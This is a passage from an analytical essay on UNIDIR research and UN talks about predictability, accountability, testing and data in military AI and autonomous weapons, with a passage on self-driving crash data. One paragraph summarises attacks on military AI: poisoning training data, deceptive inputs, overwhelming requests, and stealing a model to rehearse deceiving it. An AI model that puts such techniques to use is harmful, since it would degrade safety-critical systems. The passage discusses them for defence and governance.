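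He proposes that reviewers treat every approval as provisional and keep revising it as evidence comes in from the field. Armies would have to look for that evidence rather than wait for complaints, and they would have to share it. A platoon that sees one mistaken attack will probably dismiss it as an accident, while an officer who reads reports from several platoons may notice a pattern. Recordings of each system's inputs and outputs would help investigators reconstruct what happened.

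Commanders would have to respond before anyone knew the exact cause. In the drone case, they could ground the drones, fly them only after checking that no local civilians were in the area, or keep them for defence against counterattacks. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to check only for people in distinctive clothing, because at that stage the clothing is only a suspected cause. With the language model, the only safe immediate response is to stop using it. Even if engineers discovered that urgency was the cause, telling officers to avoid words like "faster" would not be enough, since the model might also react to anger or desperation.

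This approach reduces the accountability paradox. Once reports show that a system keeps misidentifying civilians, its next mistake of that kind is foreseeable, and a commander who keeps using it has little excuse. But the approach also gives commanders a reason not to look for risks. Kwik notes that if a commander did not actually know about a risk that someone could have discovered, prosecutors cannot establish the guilty state of mind they need. He assumes that armies act in good faith, and he offers the approach as best practice, not as an existing legal duty.

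There are practical limits too. Kwik cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, which found that American assessments after strikes had too few resources and incomplete data. Such assessments also tend to focus on whether an attack achieved its military aim. An army cannot learn from the deaths it causes if it does not find out whom it killed. And some failures are so serious that preventing a repeat is little comfort.

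### What artificial data can repair

Another remedy is to fill the gaps in the training data with artificial examples. UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme published an introduction to such "synthetic data" in 2023. Its author, Harry Deng, thanked Persi Paoli for his advice and drew on *Known Unknowns* to describe the problem.

Armies need more varied data than they can easily collect. A drone that flies at high altitude photographs everything from steep angles, so its pictures may be of little use for training one that flies low. Some important scenes are rare. Deng gives the example of people standing on their roofs to escape a flood, whom a rescue system would need to recognise. Developers can simulate such scenes and vary the light, distance and angle. The computer can label each picture automatically, because the simulation specifies what the picture shows. Developers can also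 add synthetic examples of whatever is scarce in the original data. In a civilian experiment with measurements of air quality, a program trained on synthetic data made better predictions than one trained on the original data, perhaps because the synthetic set filled gaps left by a faulty sensor.

Part of the shortage, though, arises because existing data is poorly shared and labelled. Deng cites a survey of US defence personnel in which only 29 per cent said that more than three quarters of the data reached the right people. Among active-duty personnel, 13 per cent said that their agency had effective systems for labelling data. Synthetic images may reduce the need for some of this data, but they will not get departments to share what they have.

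Synthetic data also have a "reality gap". A simulation always differs slightly from the world, and a machine-learning program may learn to exploit those differences, so that it performs well in the simulation but badly outside it. Synthetic data can also amplify bias in the original data they are based on. Using too much synthetic data can make a program fit its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones. An enemy could also tamper with synthetic data, although Deng thinks this is harder than tampering with data from distant or uncontrolled places.

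In the invented example above, developers who accurately simulated half of the untested conditions might cut the failure rate from 5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. That would be worth doing, but they would first have to realise that those conditions were missing. Some simulations can produce behaviour that their designers did not expect, which may reveal a few more gaps, but only within the simulated environment that the designers built.

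### Evidence from roads and from Iran

Self-driving cars offer a partial test of Holland Michel's claims because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, compared the causes of these crashes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). The figures below are for California in 2023.

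| Type of crash | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, when a car brakes for something that is not there | 50% | No |
| Poor response to unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed detection of a real object | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

According to Cummings, the two largest categories emerged only once the cars were on real roads. This fits *Known Unknowns* well. Researchers had long known that a car's software could detect an obstacle that did not exist, but they did not know how often this would happen in traffic or what would trigger it. Shadows and low sun are possible causes, and Cummings knows of no way to prevent the problem.

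The figures are less dramatic than they look, because they are shares of crashes and do not show how often the cars fail per mile. The false detections are only "possible" ones, inferred from cases in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind, and about 30 per cent of crashes involving human drivers are also of that kind. If engineers fix the problems they anticipate, most of the remaining crashes will come from problems they did not anticipate. This supports Holland Michel, since it means that good engineering does not prevent unexpected failures.

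A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how incomplete data can hurt someone. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors to detect her. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI and share the results, because simulation alone would miss too much. She is right that simulation is not enough, but a range would reveal less about military AI than public roads have revealed about self-driving cars. Those cars encountered unexpected situations over years of driving among people who were not taking part in a test, and a range has no real enemy. She also argues against putting generative AI into weapons, but she relies largely on tests of GPT-4 and other old models, which are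 weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Palantir's Maven system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

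If the officials are right, the strike resembles the reconnaissance drone example, because in both cases people acted on bad information about who was there. But it would not be a true known unknown, because armies have always had to worry about old intelligence and somebody had apparently given a warning. The pace may have mattered more than any hidden flaw, since 1,000 targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, though, so that figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the software repeated an old error, made it harder to notice, or played no part in it.

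## How the findings entered policy, 2021 to 2026

UNIDIR wanted the diplomats in the GGE on LAWS to use its research, so in 2021 Spazian and colleagues condensed 15 of its studies into a nine-page paper. They arranged it under six subjects the group was already discussing: definitions, the characteristics of weapons, the human element, responsibility, ethics and legal reviews. Each section begins with what states had said in the talks, then gives UNIDIR's findings, with a reference to the study behind each one. A delegate preparing for a debate on legal reviews could read one or two pages instead of several reports.

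Spazian and colleagues discuss predictability and understandability under both the characteristics of weapons and the human element. Under the human element, they write that human involvement can work only if a system is appropriately predictable and understandable. A government that insists on human control therefore has a reason to care about both properties, even if it has no interest in how neural networks work.

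*Known Unknowns* proposes no treaty wording, so its influence is hard to trace. States had already raised biased data sets in the GGE's 2019 report, two years before the paper appeared, and many diplomats considered predictability vital before UNIDIR published anything on it. Phrases in later drafts that resemble the paper's may have come from UNIDIR, the ICRC or the states themselves.

### The 2024 policy brief

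In March 2024, UNIDIR and Microsoft held the first Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which brought together experts from industry, civil society and other fields. The participants chose six priorities: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, life cycle management and the risk that AI will destabilise relations between states. Persi Paoli and his colleague Yasmin Afina wrote a policy brief on the results for an international summit on military AI in Seoul that September.

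In 2020, Holland Michel wanted a common taxonomy. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Afina and Persi Paoli instead report the view that universal definitions are unattainable and that arguing about them can hold up progress. They propose a "living" lexicon that would record how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control". This would help diplomats discover when they mean different things by the same word, but it would not give their governments a common basis for comparing test results.

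Afina and Persi Paoli ask for verifiable standards on how armies and companies collect, process and store data. They also want a forum where states and companies can share ways of checking data quality. One of their worries is that companies may have trained off-the-shelf software on data that do not suit the buyer's purpose. In places where people customarily carry guns, a program trained on data from elsewhere may treat a gun as a sign of hostility. The army that bought the program may not know what data the company used.

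Life cycle management means controlling a system from its design until its disposal. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend guidelines on the responsibilities buyers and sellers have to each other, including support after the sale. They focus particularly on old systems, which an army might dispose of by selling them. They want sellers to disclose how a system was used, because its past use could make it behave unexpectedly for the new owner.

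They also call for repeated legal reviews because they consider AI systems "ever-learning". This is true of some systems, but many stop learning after training and change only when someone installs an update. Kwik's argument for repeated reviews is stronger because it also covers systems that never change.

Microsoft partnered with UNIDIR on RAISE and helped fund the programme. The brief favours incentives for industry but also calls for ways to monitor, enforce and verify compliance.

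### The 2025 road map

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, and invited states and others to submit their views. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) proposed ten next steps in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*. Like *Modernizing Arms Control*, the paper covers much more than weapons.

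They cite *Known Unknowns* on data but change the meaning of its title. They use the phrase to mean hidden vulnerabilities or unusual cases that designers "did not anticipate". Holland Michel meant that people anticipate failure but not the form it will take, and his paradox about responsibility depends on that.

One of their examples is a surveillance drone that misidentifies a civilian man as a combatant because most of the combatants in its training data were men. If 80 per cent of the men in the training pictures are combatants but only 2 per cent of the men in a town are, a program that treats being male as strong evidence of being a combatant will misidentify many civilians. More pictures of the same kind would not help, since they would contain the same imbalance.

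Persi Paoli and colleagues draw on a 2023 UNIDIR report on AI risks by Ioana Puscas to describe deliberate attacks on AI, which they sort by purpose. Some attackers want to make a system perform worse by corrupting its training data, feeding it deceptive inputs or overwhelming it with requests. Others want to steal the data behind the system or copy the model. An enemy with a copy could practise deceiving it in private, which would make deceptive inputs more dangerous.

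The road map describes the black box as an unresolved technical problem. It suggests that states should at least keep thorough documentation and preserve evidence so that they can meet their legal duty to investigate possible violations. A record of a system's inputs and actions may not explain why it acted as it did, but it can show whether an operator overruled a warning or the system never gave one. An army can start keeping such records without waiting for better explanation tools.

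They warn that a system tested and approved for the desert may not work in snow. This is a particular problem for alliances, whose members often share models and training data. A small army that buys a system from an ally may assume the ally's tests are enough, but it needs new tests for its own terrain.

Five of the seven national steps deal with these problems most directly.

| Step | What it asks for |
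|---|---|
| 5. Governance and review | Legal reviews during development and again before deployment |
| 6. Transparency and accountability | Detailed logs, reports of malfunctions, and technical experts in accident investigations |
| 7. Data governance | Representative data sets, regular checks and protection against tampering |
| 8. Life cycle management | Testing during development, monitoring in use and a way for humans to override the system |
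| 9. Training | Personnel who know the test conditions, the benchmarks and the results |

The training step may be the most useful in the field. An officer who knows that a system passed its tests only in the desert can see that snow is a risk without understanding neural networks. This reasoning is close to Wood's view that soldiers mainly need to know when a weapon works and when it does not.

The authors are more hopeful about AI in another passage. They suggest it could help commanders judge proportionality by combining data on blast radius, population density and timing. It could, but the result would depend on the same fallible data, and a precise figure may look more convincing than an officer's guess.

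Persi Paoli and colleagues also propose confidence-building measures, steps that states take to reduce mistrust and misreading. Puscas's 2023 report was also about these measures. The road map's list includes exchanging information, giving notice of some exercises that involve AI, setting up joint groups of technical experts, and reporting accidents and near misses. Reporting near misses best fits Holland Michel's findings, because it could warn other armies about system behaviour that surprised one of them. But it would also reveal a system's weaknesses to an enemy. Allies might share such reports fairly freely, but rivals would probably share only faults they had already fixed.

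### What the Geneva drafts required

The GGE had been working since 2024 on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the text could become a treaty or remain non-binding. Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. In Holland Michel's terms, this is a rule about predictability of effects, like the one the ICRC proposed in 2021.

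Under the same text, states should limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should not let it significantly change its own mission, including by learning in the field, without human intervention. The people responsible should understand its capabilities and limits, and operators should have interfaces they can understand.

However, the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" do not appear in the December text. Some participants in a January 2026 consultation asked for previously agreed language on the first three to be restored, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil society record of the talks.

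The draft final report that the chair circulated in July contained all four words. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph. The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable conditions, and required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. "Adequately" leaves the threshold as open as "sufficiently" did in the ICRC's 2021 proposal.

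At the group's last session, one delegation welcomed the new wording and said that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to an automatically generated United Nations transcript. The secretariat circulated another draft on 3 September, according to the UNODA page for the meeting, and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats preparing for the convention's Review Conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement that people can understand an autonomous weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs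 were missing. It did not say which ones, and In den Bosch did not mention explainability, so it is unclear from their statements whether the July wording survived.

The ICRC had already found two serious gaps in the July draft. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes it. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object, so the restriction would have made a weapon's effects easier to predict without any improvement in the AI.

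### How the mandate ended

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its text and decide how to continue the work. Support for a treaty had been growing. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March session. In November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its latest count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

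But the convention works by consensus, so a large majority is not enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. In March, In den Bosch had said that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty, as ThePrint reported. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the Review Conference on 18 November, the ICRC warned that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control. States did not agree to negotiate a binding ban, and the talks ended with "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

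Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to talk would solve nothing, and that many national approaches could undermine international law. The same criticism applies to the voluntary norms in the 2025 road map. Persi Paoli and colleagues had anticipated part of it, writing that voluntary norms would not stop states from negotiating binding rules on particular uses, including autonomous weapons, and that a general framework could let specialist bodies concentrate on those rules. Their model was the UN's programme on small arms, the subject of Persi Paoli's first work for UNIDIR.

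Their reply is convincing for decision-support software, where states have barely begun and even a modest agreement would be progress. It is weaker for autonomous weapons, where states already have an agreed text but a few governments have not consented to making it binding. Still, Russia joined the consensus on the GGE's report while rejecting new restrictions, so governments that would refuse a treaty may accept a non-binding text. Judging by Austria's complaint, reaching that consensus meant weakening the text.

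### What became of the recommendations

The 2020 report's first recommendation, a common taxonomy, has had partial success. After years of argument, the GGE on LAWS agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon, so the 2024 brief was too pessimistic about shared definitions. But the group's December text did not define predictability or understandability, the terms Holland Michel most wanted to clarify.

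He also recommended learning from people outside the military. RAISE did some of this by bringing in industry. Afina and Persi Paoli pointed to existing work at the standards bodies IEEE and ISO, mainly so that new efforts would not duplicate it, but they did not identify a civilian standard that armies could adopt.

UNIDIR has come closest to answering what levels of predictability and understandability are appropriate through its work on scenarios. In March 2026 it previewed a field manual that describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions about each. According to UNODA, it then ran four morning workshops for delegates during the GGE's last session. Working through cases is sensible, since Holland Michel thought the right level depends on the use. But two governments could still reach different answers about the same scenario.

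Work on standard metrics has made the least progress. In 2024, Afina and Persi Paoli were still asking states to agree on technical benchmarks and to translate legal duties into technical requirements. A year later, Persi Paoli and colleagues deferred technical instruments on testing to a later stage and noted that experts still disagreed about what standard a legal review should apply. Without standard metrics, each government decides for itself what counts as "adequately predictable".

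The GGE's drafts include both training and testing, on the assumption that they can give people a robust understanding of AI. Holland Michel had asked whether they could do this at all, so their inclusion is less of a success than it looks.

The remedies proposed in 2021 have fared somewhat better in written texts. The December text treats an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components, which fits the advice to examine the whole system. It calls for realistic simulations, measures against biased data and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It does not mention enemies who feed a system false data, although that was one of Holland Michel's main concerns. In March 2026, at an event that Canada's defence department helped to host, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented a report that urged states to build their legal duties into how they buy military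 AI.

None of this is good evidence of what armies do, because many keep their legal reviews secret and the GGE's text does not bind them. Even a government that followed the December text could miss some failures. The text calls for a new review after a significant modification to a weapon, but nobody had modified the drones in Kwik's hypothetical case. The army would discover their flaw only by investigating the first deaths, which the text also requires, and would then have to take the drones out of use to prevent more.
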